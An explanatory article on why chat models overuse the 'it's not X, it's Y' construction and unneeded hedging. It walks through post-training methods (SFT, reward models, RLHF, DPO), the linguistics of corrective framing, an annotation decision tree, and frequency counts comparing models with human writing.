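# The "it's not X, it's Y" construction and unneeded hedging in chat models

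## The two habits and how a chat model is trained

A chat model is a computer program that answers questions in writing. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. Two habits are common in chat models' answers. The first is denying one description of a thing and then asserting another, as in "it's not X, it's Y". The second is hedging statements that don't need it.

Suppose someone asks why dough made with water straight from the kettle stayed flat. An invented answer with both habits:

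> This isn't a kneading problem, it's a temperature problem. Yeast isn't just an ingredient, it's a living organism, and boiling water may potentially harm it. It's worth noting that every kitchen is different, but you might want to consider trying lukewarm water next time.

The same answer without them:

> The boiling water killed the yeast, which is a living organism. Use lukewarm water next time.

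The second version has 16 words to the first one's 44, and the advice is the same.

The first habit is corrective framing, in which the writer sets aside one description (the rejected alternative) to assert another (the asserted alternative). It also comes as "not just X but Y", "Y, not X" and "Y rather than X". Writers ordinarily use it to correct a mistaken belief. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Mandarin form of the construction, gives the example of a slow computer. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" helps a user who has just upgraded the processor and seen no improvement, because that user has a reason to suspect the processor. The same sentence is unhelpful when the answer has already ruled out the processor, or when nothing has brought it up, just as nobody had mentioned kneading in the dough example.

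A hedge is wording that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "it depends" or a disclaimer. A forecaster who says rain is likely and a doctor who says a rash usually clears within a week are both hedging, and their listeners learn how far to rely on each claim. A hedge is unwarranted when it gives the reader no information about how likely the claim is to be wrong or where the claim stops applying. For example, boiling water reliably kills baker's yeast, so saying it "may potentially" do so is misleading. Adding that "every kitchen is different" is uninformative because the phrase would fit any answer about cooking.

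### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The first and usually largest stage of training produces a base model. In this stage, developers adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next in a vast body of text, most of it from the web.

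A base model continues whatever text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

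Post-training, the extra training that teaches a model to answer questions and follow instructions, affects how often particular wordings appear. A team at Carnegie Mellon University prompted models with extracts from TV scripts, academic articles and other genres and compared the results with human text. Johndrow's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, the university's account of the work, reports that the models used present participial clauses ("Brian, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") at two to five times the human rate, and that versions of ChatGPT used "tapestry" about 150 times as often as people do. The differences from human writing were largest in models that had gone through post-training.

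A learned habit here means that training has made a wording more likely, so it appears in more answers than before. The term doesn't imply that the model intends anything. If a model opens half its replies with "it's worth noting", its parameters make those tokens likely at the start of a reply.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step of post-training. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the base model to predict the answers token by token, as in pretraining. They don't train it to predict the prompts. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose methods were later used for ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3's SFT dataset has about a million, and Lambert describes it as primarily synthetic, with GPT-4o and a Llama model among the sources. SFT raises the probability of whatever wording the examples contain, so a model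 trained on GPT-4o's answers can pick up their mannerisms.

### Preferences as odds and as scores

SFT supplies only good answers. The next stage uses comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The two answers form a preference pair. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

The rater can also be a language model, called an LLM judge. It receives the prompt, the two answers and written instructions. Under one much-copied set of instructions, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, the judge is to consider helpfulness, accuracy and depth, among other things, and ignore the length and order of the answers. Both kinds of rater are in use. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), a study of corrective framing in research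 papers, examined four public collections of pairs. GPT-4 rated the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o rated the 270,000 in the Tülu 3 mixture. People rated the 7,000 in HelpSteer2 and the 22,000 in HelpSteer3.

Whoever does the rating, the chosen/rejected label applies to the whole answer and does not record which sentence led to the choice. Training therefore reinforces any feature that appears more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones, along with the qualities the rater had in mind.

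Researchers measure that credit with an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Take 100 pairs of equally good answers in which only one answer contains a certain phrase. If the phrase makes no difference, raters choose the answer with it 50 times, and the odds are 50 to 50, or 1. If they choose it 55 times, the odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22. The odds ratio is 1.22 divided by 1, which means the phrase multiplies the odds of being chosen by 1.22. A ratio of 1 means the phrase has no effect, and a ratio below 1 means it makes an answer less likely to be chosen. Real answers differ in many ways, so Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate the ratio for each wording with a statistical model that holds the difference in length fixed. The model controls for nothing else, so the ratio can still reflect some other quality of the answers that contain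 the wording.

A reward model turns comparisons like these into a score for a single answer. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the reward *r*. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it the same.

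To train the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>), averaged over all pairs. For one pair, this loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so the pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong affect its parameters most.

Under the formula, the odds that A beats B are *e* raised to the power of the difference in their rewards. The phrase with an odds ratio of 1.22 therefore corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.2, which is small on this scale.

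### Training against the reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers to a large set of prompts and the reward model scores them. The learning algorithm then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less so. The reward model is a stand-in for what raters want, and a model that chases the score without limit drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

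$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

In this objective, *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer, π is the model being trained, and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the model as it was after SFT. 𝔼 is an average over prompts and answers. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. β sets how heavily that difference is penalized, so a smaller β lets the model move further from π<sub>ref</sub> to increase its reward.

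This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z*(*x*) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rest of the formula multiplies the probability that the starting model gives an answer by *e* to the power of reward divided by β. Dividing by β can turn a slight preference into a strong habit.

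If the starting model uses the phrase with the reward edge of 0.2 in one answer out of ten, and answers with and without it otherwise earn the same reward, then training with β at 1 raises the share of answers with the phrase from 10% to 12%. With β at 0.5, the share rises to 14%. With β at 0.1, the odds go up by a factor of *e*², about 7.4, and the phrase appears in 45% of answers, even though raters preferred it only 55% of the time. Actual training only approximates the exact solution, and a reward model may give the phrase more or less credit than the raters did, so these numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions about any particular model. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that corrective framing spread in a similar way.

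Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective and skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation above for *r*. The result is β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels as soon as one compares two answers to the same prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, the loss for one pair becomes

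$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

with *y<sub>c</sub>* for the chosen answer and *y<sub>r</sub>* for the rejected one. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. A turn of phrase that separates chosen from rejected answers can pass straight from the pairs into the model.

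Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest of the common stages, does not use preferences. Instead, a program compares the model's solution to a maths problem with the known result, or runs the model's code against tests. Two correct solutions get the same reward whatever their wording, so the check puts no direct pressure on style. Tülu 3's training ends with a small stage of this type, on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, relied on it much more heavily. DeepSeek then returned to SFT, with about 800,000 samples, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that used both checkable problems and preference-based reward models.

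Training recipes have become more varied since. Lambert describes several 2026 models whose developers train specialist models (nine for Kimi K3) and then merge their skills into one final model. He also notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. So for the most widely used commercial models, nobody outside the companies can say which training stage led to a given phrase. Researchers instead study open models and public preference data, and draw inferences from those.

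### Length, the best-studied case

Answer length illustrates the whole process, from preference pairs to the trained model. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a 2026 preprint, cites evidence that longer answers appear too often among the chosen answers in preference pairs, and that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight skew of this sort. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a benchmark of chat prompts. A variant that rescales the reward to discourage padding left the average at 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on the same benchmark still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Most of that gain evidently did not depend on longer answers.

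Corrections can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a test on school maths problems in which an older reward model gave wordy answers higher scores, while some of the best current ones gave them lower scores even when they were correct. Length is easy to measure, so developers can compare answers of the same length. Corrective framing is harder to control for because, as Peng and colleagues point out, whether it is appropriate depends on the context.

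## What the construction does and when it is called for

### The forms and what they do to the rejected alternative

Corrective framing comes in many wordings, which Zamaraeva and colleagues sort into three types. Here is each type applied to the same simple sentence:

| Type | Wordings | Example | Did John drink coffee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | "rather than", "instead of", "as opposed to" | John drank tea rather than coffee. | No |
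| Negation | "not X but Y"; "Y, not X" | John drank not coffee but tea. | No |
| Emphatic | "not just X but Y"; also with "only" or "merely" | John drank not just coffee but tea. | Yes |

They leave out "in contrast", because it usually links a sentence to the one before and often rejects nothing.

"John drank not coffee but tea" means that John drank tea and did not drink coffee. If the speaker adds "just" and says "John drank not just coffee but tea", then John drank both, and the speaker is denying only that coffee was all he drank.

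In the answer about flat dough, "This isn't a kneading problem, it's a temperature problem" is false if the cook also kneaded too little, while "This isn't just a kneading problem" would be true. Silvennoinen's *Not only apples but also oranges*, a study of the construction in British newspapers and conversation, calls the plain kind of contrast replacive and the "not just" kind additive. It also describes a restrictive kind, in which the speaker offers something smaller than the rejected alternative, as in a sports report's "There is no crisis here. Just panic."

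"It's not X, it's Y", the form people most associate with chatbots, is hard to classify. Zamaraeva and colleagues count it as emphatic because it fits the complaint that chatbots say what a thing isn't before saying what it is. But its meaning is a plain negation, since the speaker rejects the first description entirely. In Silvennoinen's data, contrasts like this one, which join two clauses without "but", are the dominant form in conversation, while newspapers use the various forms more evenly. Argumentative newspaper texts contain especially many contrasts of all kinds and sports reports far fewer, perhaps because people who argue have more opposing views to reject.

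The linguist James McCawley listed several forms of the construction that mean broadly the same thing, including "John drank tea, not coffee" and "John didn't drink coffee, he drank tea". A writer who stops using one form can therefore still make the same contrast with another.

### Older names for the same move

*Negators in Contrastive Constructions in Old English* examines "not X but Y" and "X (and) not Y" in Old English prose and glosses, so both patterns are at least nine centuries old. Their names in rhetoric are even older.

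In *Why ChatGPT writes like that*, the linguist Colin Gorrie explains that antithesis puts two opposed ideas into parallel grammar. He credits the name, Greek for "setting against", to Aristotle. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Lysander says, "Not Hermia but Helena now I love." Antithesis is broader than corrective framing, the "it's not X, it's Y" construction. Alexander Pope's "To err is human; to forgive, divine" opposes two ideas but rejects neither. To show the difference, Gorrie rewrites the line as a chatbot would: "Forgiveness isn't human — it's divine."

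The construction is also called epanorthosis, from the Greek for "correction", because the speaker revises a word, usually to strengthen it. Il Post's *Perché i chatbot sono fissati con*, an Italian article on the chatbot habit, gives the example "non bravo, bravissimo" ("not good, excellent"). It distinguishes this from antithesis, quoting Dante's description of a forest whose leaves are not green but dark. Dante's leaves really aren't green, but an excellent pianist is still a good one, so "not good, excellent" means roughly "not just good but excellent".

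In 1985 Laurence Horn called this use of "not" metalinguistic negation, and *Metalinguistic negation and echoic use* glosses it as "I object to U", where U is something someone said. Ordinary, or descriptive, negation denies a claim about the world. Someone who says "the soup isn't warm, it's scalding" agrees that the soup is above room temperature but objects to "warm" as too weak. People have to work out which kind of negation the speaker means before they can judge whether a correction is true.

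### Three conditions for a useful correction

The linguistic literature gives three conditions for using the construction well. The two alternatives have to share a dimension, the rejected one has to be a real possibility in the context, and rejecting it has to give the reader information.

Two alternatives share a dimension when they are competing answers to the same question. *Corrective but coordinates clauses not always but sometimes* (Toosarvandani, 2013) compares two English uses of "but". In "Max eats chard but hates it", the word signals a surprise, because people who eat chard generally don't hate it. In "Max doesn't eat chard, but spinach", it signals a correction instead. The speaker rejects a wrong answer to the question of which vegetable Max eats, then gives the right one.

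According to Toosarvandani, "Max doesn't eat chard, but spinach" depends on a negative question, often unspoken, which here is "What doesn't Max eat?" The first half must give one possible answer (Max doesn't eat chard), and the second half must rule out another (Max doesn't eat spinach). "Max doesn't eat chard, but on Tuesdays" fails because "on Tuesdays" isn't about what Max doesn't eat.

The same condition separates corrective framing from other sentences with "not". In one of Silvennoinen's newspaper examples, a soprano grumbles that Mozart has taken over her life. The reporter comments that she isn't really complaining, then lists the successes Mozart has brought her. The list gives a reason for the comment but no replacement for "complaining", so this is an ordinary denial.

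The second condition is that the reader has some reason to consider the rejected alternative. Silvennoinen points out that a green T-shirt is not yellow, red, black or white, so "My t-shirt is not yellow" is informative only with strong support from the context, such as a friend looking for someone in yellow. A speaker who denies one of the countless false descriptions of an object implies that somebody might have believed it.

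An alternative can be under consideration without anyone having said it. Toosarvandani considers "corrective" a misnomer because the speaker doesn't have to be correcting an earlier remark. Peng and colleagues likewise distinguish an alternative that is available to the people in a conversation from one that somebody endorses. A doctor who tells a patient with chest pain "it's not your heart, it's a pulled muscle" addresses a fear the patient has probably had but never voiced.

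Famous examples often make the rejected alternative explicit. In A Midsummer Night's Dream, Lysander declares that he loves Helena, not Hermia, just after Helena has told him to be content with Hermia, with whom he has run away. In the King James Bible, "I came not to send peace, but a sword" directly follows "Think not that I am come to send peace on earth", which states the belief being corrected. For comparison, Il Post gives an example in which a chatbot answers a request for a Paris itinerary by saying that Paris is not only the city of love but also one of the most important capitals in Europe. Nothing in the request suggests that the traveller thought otherwise.

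The third condition comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In his 1975 account of conversation, a contribution should be relevant and as informative as the exchange requires, but no more. Peng and colleagues base their test of liveness on relevance and their test of informativeness on the right amount of information. They measure informativeness against the question under discussion, meaning whatever the conversation has left open. Once the doctor has ruled out a heart problem and the patient has understood, saying so again does not answer an open question.

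The negated half of the construction adds information only when both alternatives could be true. A meeting on Tuesday is not on Wednesday, so "Tuesday, not Wednesday" adds no fact about the meeting. Silvennoinen treats the negated half as redundant because a writer can drop it without changing the conditions under which the sentence is true, and that holds for cases like this one. But Max could eat both spinach and chard, so "Max eats spinach" doesn't settle whether he eats chard. Toosarvandani's logical translation includes the fact that he doesn't.

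When X and Y exclude each other, "it's not X" informs the reader only if it corrects or prevents a mistake. If the reader was unlikely to make that mistake, the writer can delete the phrase without losing information.

### The decision tree

Peng and colleagues turned these conditions into a procedure for labelling uses of the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). The annotator reads the whole answer and identifies the two alternatives, the question under discussion and the person presumed to hold the rejected view. They also decide whether the writer is denying a fact, objecting to a word or proposing a different perspective. They then make six checks in a fixed order and must cite evidence for each.

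The first three checks look for defects. A use that has any of them gets the label "defective", and the procedure stops there.

1. **Truth.** Is the correction false or contradictory, or does it exclude something that it has no grounds to exclude?
2. **Attribution.** Does the writer ascribe a view to someone who doesn't hold it?
3. **Pragmatic defect.** Does the rejection do some specific damage to the reader's understanding, such as obscuring what a word refers to or replacing the user's question with another? The lack of a reason for the rejection isn't enough here, because check 5 covers that.

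The remaining checks test whether the correction is needed. A use that fails one of them gets the label "optional", meaning correct but unneeded.

4. **Relation.** Can the reader make out a rejection and a replacement?
5. **Licensing.** Does something in the context, apart from the construction itself, give a reason to exclude the rejected alternative?
6. **Issue advancement.** Does the correction settle an open question, supply a replacement that was missing or repair a mistaken commitment?

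A use that passes every check is "substantive".

The sentence about the slow computer, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" (reading and writing data on the disk), shows how the same wording can get different labels. If the diagnosis is right and nobody's view has been misreported, the sentence has no defects, and it passes the relation check because the CPU and the disk are rival explanations for the same slowness.

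The sentence passes the licensing check for the user whose new processor didn't help. It also gives the cause, which the user doesn't know yet, so it passes the last check and is substantive. If the processor hasn't come up, the sentence fails the licensing check and is optional. Peng and colleagues call such uses unlicensed.

When the answer has already ruled out the processor and named the disk, the sentence passes the licensing check but fails the last one, because it reopens a settled matter. It is again optional, this time as a redundant use. If the answer had only ruled out the processor, the sentence would count as an advance because it would name the disk.

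An annotator, or a program, that sees only the sentence has no way of telling these uses apart.

Two model-written sports texts from the study are harder to judge. In one, a victory speech, a swimmer with a long history of injury says that what comes to mind is "not the moment I touched the wall, but every morning of these past years". The label is substantive because a new champion would naturally think of the finish, which makes the rejected alternative plausible, and the injury gives the swimmer a reason to think of the years of training instead.

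The other is a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title. The writer claims that Messi took the title "not because he finally won" but because he gave more than twenty years for "this most complete redemption". Nobody had reduced the title to winning before the writer rejected that view, so the sentence fails the licensing check and gets the label "optional".

That label is open to dispute. Taken literally, the sentence is false, since Messi has the title because his team won the final. Peng and colleagues themselves remark that winning the final is what the title is. A false correction should fail the truth check and count as defective. An annotator can call the sentence optional only by reading it figuratively, as a comment on what the title meant. The annotator has to choose a reading before the first check in the tree, and here that choice decides the label.

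### How models and people scored

Peng and colleagues applied the tree to 308 uses from answers by five commercial models (GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM and Qwen). Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled all but one, an item about cybersecurity that it refused to label, and people then reviewed the 307 labels. For comparison, they also applied the tree to 33 uses from a collection of Chinese texts written by people, which includes student essays, exam answers and replies on community websites.

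| Label | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 141 (45.9%) | 21 (63.6%) |
| Optional, unlicensed | 74 (24.1%) | 4 (12.1%) |
| Optional, redundant | 86 (28.0%) | 7 (21.2%) |
| Optional, no recoverable rejection and replacement | 2 (0.7%) | 0 |
| Defective | 4 (1.3%) | 1 (3.0%) |
| **Total** | **307** | **33** |

The construction was optional in 52.8% of the models' uses and 33.3% of the human ones. Only four of the models' corrections were defective: two conflicted with the facts and two misattributed a view. Checking answers for errors would therefore miss nearly all the unneeded corrections, because most of them are true. The largest difference was in unlicensed uses, whose share was twice as high among the models.

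Redundant corrections tend to come late in an answer. The median redundant correction appears 86% of the way through, compared with 54% for unlicensed corrections and 34% for substantive ones. Phrases that announce a summary precede about a third of redundant corrections but only 8% of substantive ones. Many redundant corrections thus appear where a model sums up its answer and repeats a contrast it has already drawn.

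The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. It includes only 33 human uses, so a standard 95% interval for the share that are substantive runs from about 47% to 78%, and the lower end is just above the models' 46%. Changing six labels would close the gap. The human uses also had a different labeller, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and nobody reviewed its work, so some of the difference between models and people could come from the labelling. People and models also responded to different prompts, which changes how often there is a misconception to correct.

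The labels involve a good deal of judgement. Two people with a background in linguistics independently labelled the same 100 cases, and they agreed on whether a case was substantive, optional or defective in 77 of them. If they had assigned labels at random in the proportions found for the models, they would have agreed in about 49. Agreement fell to 66 when they also had to match on the exact check that a use failed. The finding that models write many correct but unneeded contrasts can still hold despite this disagreement, because so many uses fall into that group. The exact share is much less certain, and Peng and colleagues warn against treating it as a precise estimate for model writing in general.

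All of these results concern Mandarin. Peng and colleagues designed the tree to handle English "it's not X, it's Y" too, but they haven't tested it there. They cite a 2016 comparison by Fangfang Tan that gives some reason to expect it to work, since Tan found that speakers of both languages use the construction to correct both facts and wording. But by 2010 Chinese linguists had also described a "pseudo-denial" use, in which the writer isn't correcting a claim that anyone holds. Some uses that fail the licensing check could belong to this established pattern, which English may not have to the same degree.

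The labels also cover only plain negation. The study doesn't include *bujin X, erqie Y*, a separate Mandarin construction for "not just X but Y". The writer accepts X in that form, so the tree would need a different licensing check, in which the annotator asks whether the reader had any reason to think X was a complete description.

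## How often models use the construction and at which training stage it appears

Current commercial chat models use corrective framing an estimated 2.5 to 18 times as often as people do, depending on the wording, the language and the kind of text. The open models that researchers can examine at each training stage mostly use it no more often than people do, so it is still unknown which stage causes the overuse.

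### Research papers in 2019 and 2026

Zamaraeva and colleagues counted six contrast wordings in papers on natural language processing, the field that works on language models. They compared 4,744 papers from 2019, before researchers commonly wrote with chatbots, with 1,821 papers that appeared online between January and September 2026. The 2019 papers come from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and the 2026 papers use the association's format.

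A program searched the text for each wording. Some matches were false positives, so GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, checked 50 random matches for each wording and year. The rates below are matches per 1,000 words.

| Wording | Rate, 2019 | Genuine matches, 2019 | Rate, 2026 | Genuine matches, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rather than" | 0.134 | 100% | 0.993 | 100% |
| "instead of" | 0.165 | 100% | 0.105 | 98% |
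| "as opposed to" | 0.025 | 100% | 0.007 | 100% |
| "X, not Y" | 0.049 | 38% | 0.201 | 94% |
| "not X but Y" | 0.097 | 58% | 0.126 | 84% |
| "not only/just/merely X but Y" | 0.079 | 100% | 0.119 | 98% |

The rate of "rather than" rose sevenfold. The share of papers containing it rose from 36% in 2019 to 94% in 2026. The average number of uses per paper went from less than one to eight, partly because papers got longer.

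"X, not Y" rose even more steeply. Most of its 2019 matches were false positives, because a comma before "not" often doesn't mark a contrast. Multiplying each year's rate by its share of genuine matches gives about 0.019 for 2019 and 0.189 for 2026, a tenfold rise.

Little of this increase comes from authors swapping one connective for another. "Instead of" and "as opposed to" together fell by about 0.08 uses per 1,000 words, while "rather than" rose by 0.86. Excluding false alarms, the six wordings for this kind of contrast together became about three times as common, rising from 0.48 to 1.51 uses per 1,000 words.

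The table leaves out "it's not X, it's Y", the wording that people mock most in chatbots. In this genre, which has the most careful English counts, it was too rare in both years to give a usable rate.

### Papers that models wrote from real abstracts

NLP changed a great deal between 2019 and 2026, and new topics could have brought new wordings. To see what models do with the same material, Zamaraeva and colleagues gave them the titles and abstracts of real papers and asked for full papers of about 6,400 words. The instructions contained none of the contrast wordings.

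Three OpenAI models each wrote 400 papers, half from 2019 abstracts and half from 2026 ones. Three of Anthropic's Claude models and three versions of Tülu 3 8B, a small relative of the open model described earlier, wrote papers from 100 of the same abstracts. Nine of those abstracts were excluded because one Tülu version refused the task or wrote only a stub. The table gives uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words in first drafts.

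| Writer | From 2019 abstracts | From 2026 abstracts | Average words per paper (2019 abstracts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | 1.06 | 4,493 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 | 1,473 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 1.80 | 8,453 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 2.24 | 5,861 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.19 | 3,708 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 1.06 | 8,246 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 7,514 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 0.04 | 0.44 | 1,296 |
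| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1,551 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 0.04 | 0.21 | 1,658 |

The 2019 column is the cleaner comparison because the original authors wrote without chatbots. GPT-6 Sol used "rather than" 18 times as often as they did, and both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol used the phrase in every paper. The Claude models received a smaller set of abstracts, for which the original authors' rate was 0.07, and used the phrase at least ten times as often. GPT-4o and Tülu 3 stayed close to the human rate.

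In the 2026 column, the Claude models and the human authors use the construction at almost the same rate. Zamaraeva and colleagues note that they would expect this if many of those authors had written with a model like Claude, though the similarity can't prove that they did.

Every model used the phrase more when it started from a 2026 abstract. GPT-4o's rate more than tripled, though it dates from 2024 and can't have learned the style of 2026 papers in training. Only the title and abstract in the request changed, so their topic or wording evidently caused the increase. A model's rate therefore depends partly on who is asking and how they write.

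Counting only one wording can also be misleading. GPT-6 Sol uses "rather than" only slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in papers written from 2019 abstracts, it also used "X, not Y" 1.23 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.22 for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 0.10 for the Claude models. Together, GPT-6 Sol used the two wordings 3.2 times per 1,000 words and GPT-5.6 Sol used them 1.8 times.

### Mandarin answers

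Peng and colleagues measured how often five commercial models use *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y") in answers to 1,061 Chinese prompts. People used the construction 0.94 times per 10,000 Chinese characters. The rate was 2.5 times as high for GLM, 3.6 times for Gemini, 4.9 times for GPT, 7.2 times for Qwen and 9.2 times for DeepSeek. The share of answers with at least one use ranged from 12% for GLM to 34% for Qwen.

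The human rate comes from only 38 uses, so chance could have made it about a third too high or too low. Even if the true human rate were a third higher, GLM would still use the construction nearly twice as often as people.

The choice of human texts matters more. People weren't answering the models' prompts, and how often they used the construction varied widely with the task. Their rate per 10,000 characters was 1.3 in answers to general questions, 0.2 in answers to professional ones, and zero in 100,000 characters of role-played conversation. Peng and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing people and models on four kinds of task and giving each equal weight. They also used a broader definition for people, counting uses without a comma and uses that run across two sentences, which if anything makes the gap look smaller than it is.

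### Counts by companies and journalists

The digital marketing agency Graphite compared 10,000 web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles that nine recent models wrote on matching topics (*AI tells*, by Druck, Paredes and Smith, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used corrective framing at about 12 times the human rate, according to a summary of the study by Zamaraeva and colleagues.

Graphite's broad category includes "rather than", "not just" and "not simply", but also "does not", which appears in plain denials such as "the app does not work offline". Its figure of 12 therefore measures something different from the 18 for "rather than" in research papers. Graphite also has a business interest in how AI-written articles compare with human ones.

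Pangram has a more direct interest in telling AI and human writing apart, since it sells a tool for detecting AI text. It estimates that "not just X but Y" is three times as common in AI writing as in human writing. Will Oremus reports the estimate in his Atlantic article *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious* (2026), where a Pangram engineer also says that all the major chatbots rely on the device to varying degrees. The increase is modest compared with those for "rather than". In research papers, too, "not only/just/merely X but Y" rose by only half between 2019 and 2026.

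The financial publication Barron's searched press releases, regulatory filings and transcripts of analyst calls from large US companies for the pattern "It's not just a ___, it's a ___". The Decoder's *Corporate America's favorite ChatGPT phrase doubled twice since 2024* reports that the pattern appeared in about 46 documents in 2022, 49 in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025.

These are counts of documents, so they would also rise if companies published more or if the library Barron's searched grew. To explain the whole increase, either change would have had to quadruple the pool of documents in two years. The counts were flat from 2022 to 2023, which suggests that the pool was growing slowly.

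### The rise in writing that people sign

The corporate documents and the 2026 research papers are credited to people and companies, but the construction in them could still have come from chatbots. Some authors publish text that a chatbot drafted, and others may have picked up the wording from reading chatbots' text.

*Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026) quotes some of the sentences that Barron's found. Citizens Financial Group told its shareholders, "Our ship is not just on the horizon—it is coming in." The chief executive of the software company Synopsys said on an earnings call that engineering AI's future "is not just a software challenge, it's a physics challenge." Both companies told Barron's that their communications teams use AI assistance. Schwab, another company on Barron's list, said its sentence was "100% human-generated".

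Zamaraeva and colleagues had Claude draft text throughout their paper, then edited it by hand and removed ten uses of "rather than". Editing like this complicates every count of such phrases. The paper cites Geng and Trotta (2025), who found that some words associated with ChatGPT later became less common in research papers while others kept becoming more common. An author who knows to delete "delve" may well leave "rather than" alone, because it is an ordinary English phrase.

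These counts can't distinguish chatbot drafts from human writers' imitations of them. In Barron's count, "not just" began to climb in 2024, the year after ChatGPT's first full year. The research papers come only from 2019 and 2026, so the rise of "rather than" can be dated only to sometime between those years.

### Base, SFT and DPO versions of the same model

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after a training stage is the most direct way to see what that stage changed.

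Peng and colleagues gave their 1,061 prompts to 12 checkpoints from five open model families, all with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows how much the rate of *bushi X, ershi Y* changed at each training stage, in uses per 10,000 characters, counting spaces and punctuation.

| Model family | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | no checkpoint |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
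| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | no checkpoint |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | no checkpoint |

All seven changes are tiny increases. DPO adds one use in about 65,000 characters for Tülu 3. On the same measure, the commercial models range from 1.10 for GLM to 3.13 for Qwen, so the largest increase in the table is only 15% of the lowest commercial rate. Ten of the 12 checkpoints in which Peng and colleagues look for the habit's origin use the construction about half as often as people do, or less.

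Rates this low are also sensitive to how long the answers are. Peng and colleagues break the rate down as

$$I = 10^4 \cdot \frac{A \times B}{\bar{\ell}}$$

where *A* is the share of answers that contain the construction, *B* is the average number of uses in those answers, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of all answers in characters. Suppose two models each use the construction once in 10% of their answers. If one writes 500 characters per answer and the other 2,000, their rates are 2 and 0.5. The second model looks four times as restrained even though it uses the construction in just as many answers.

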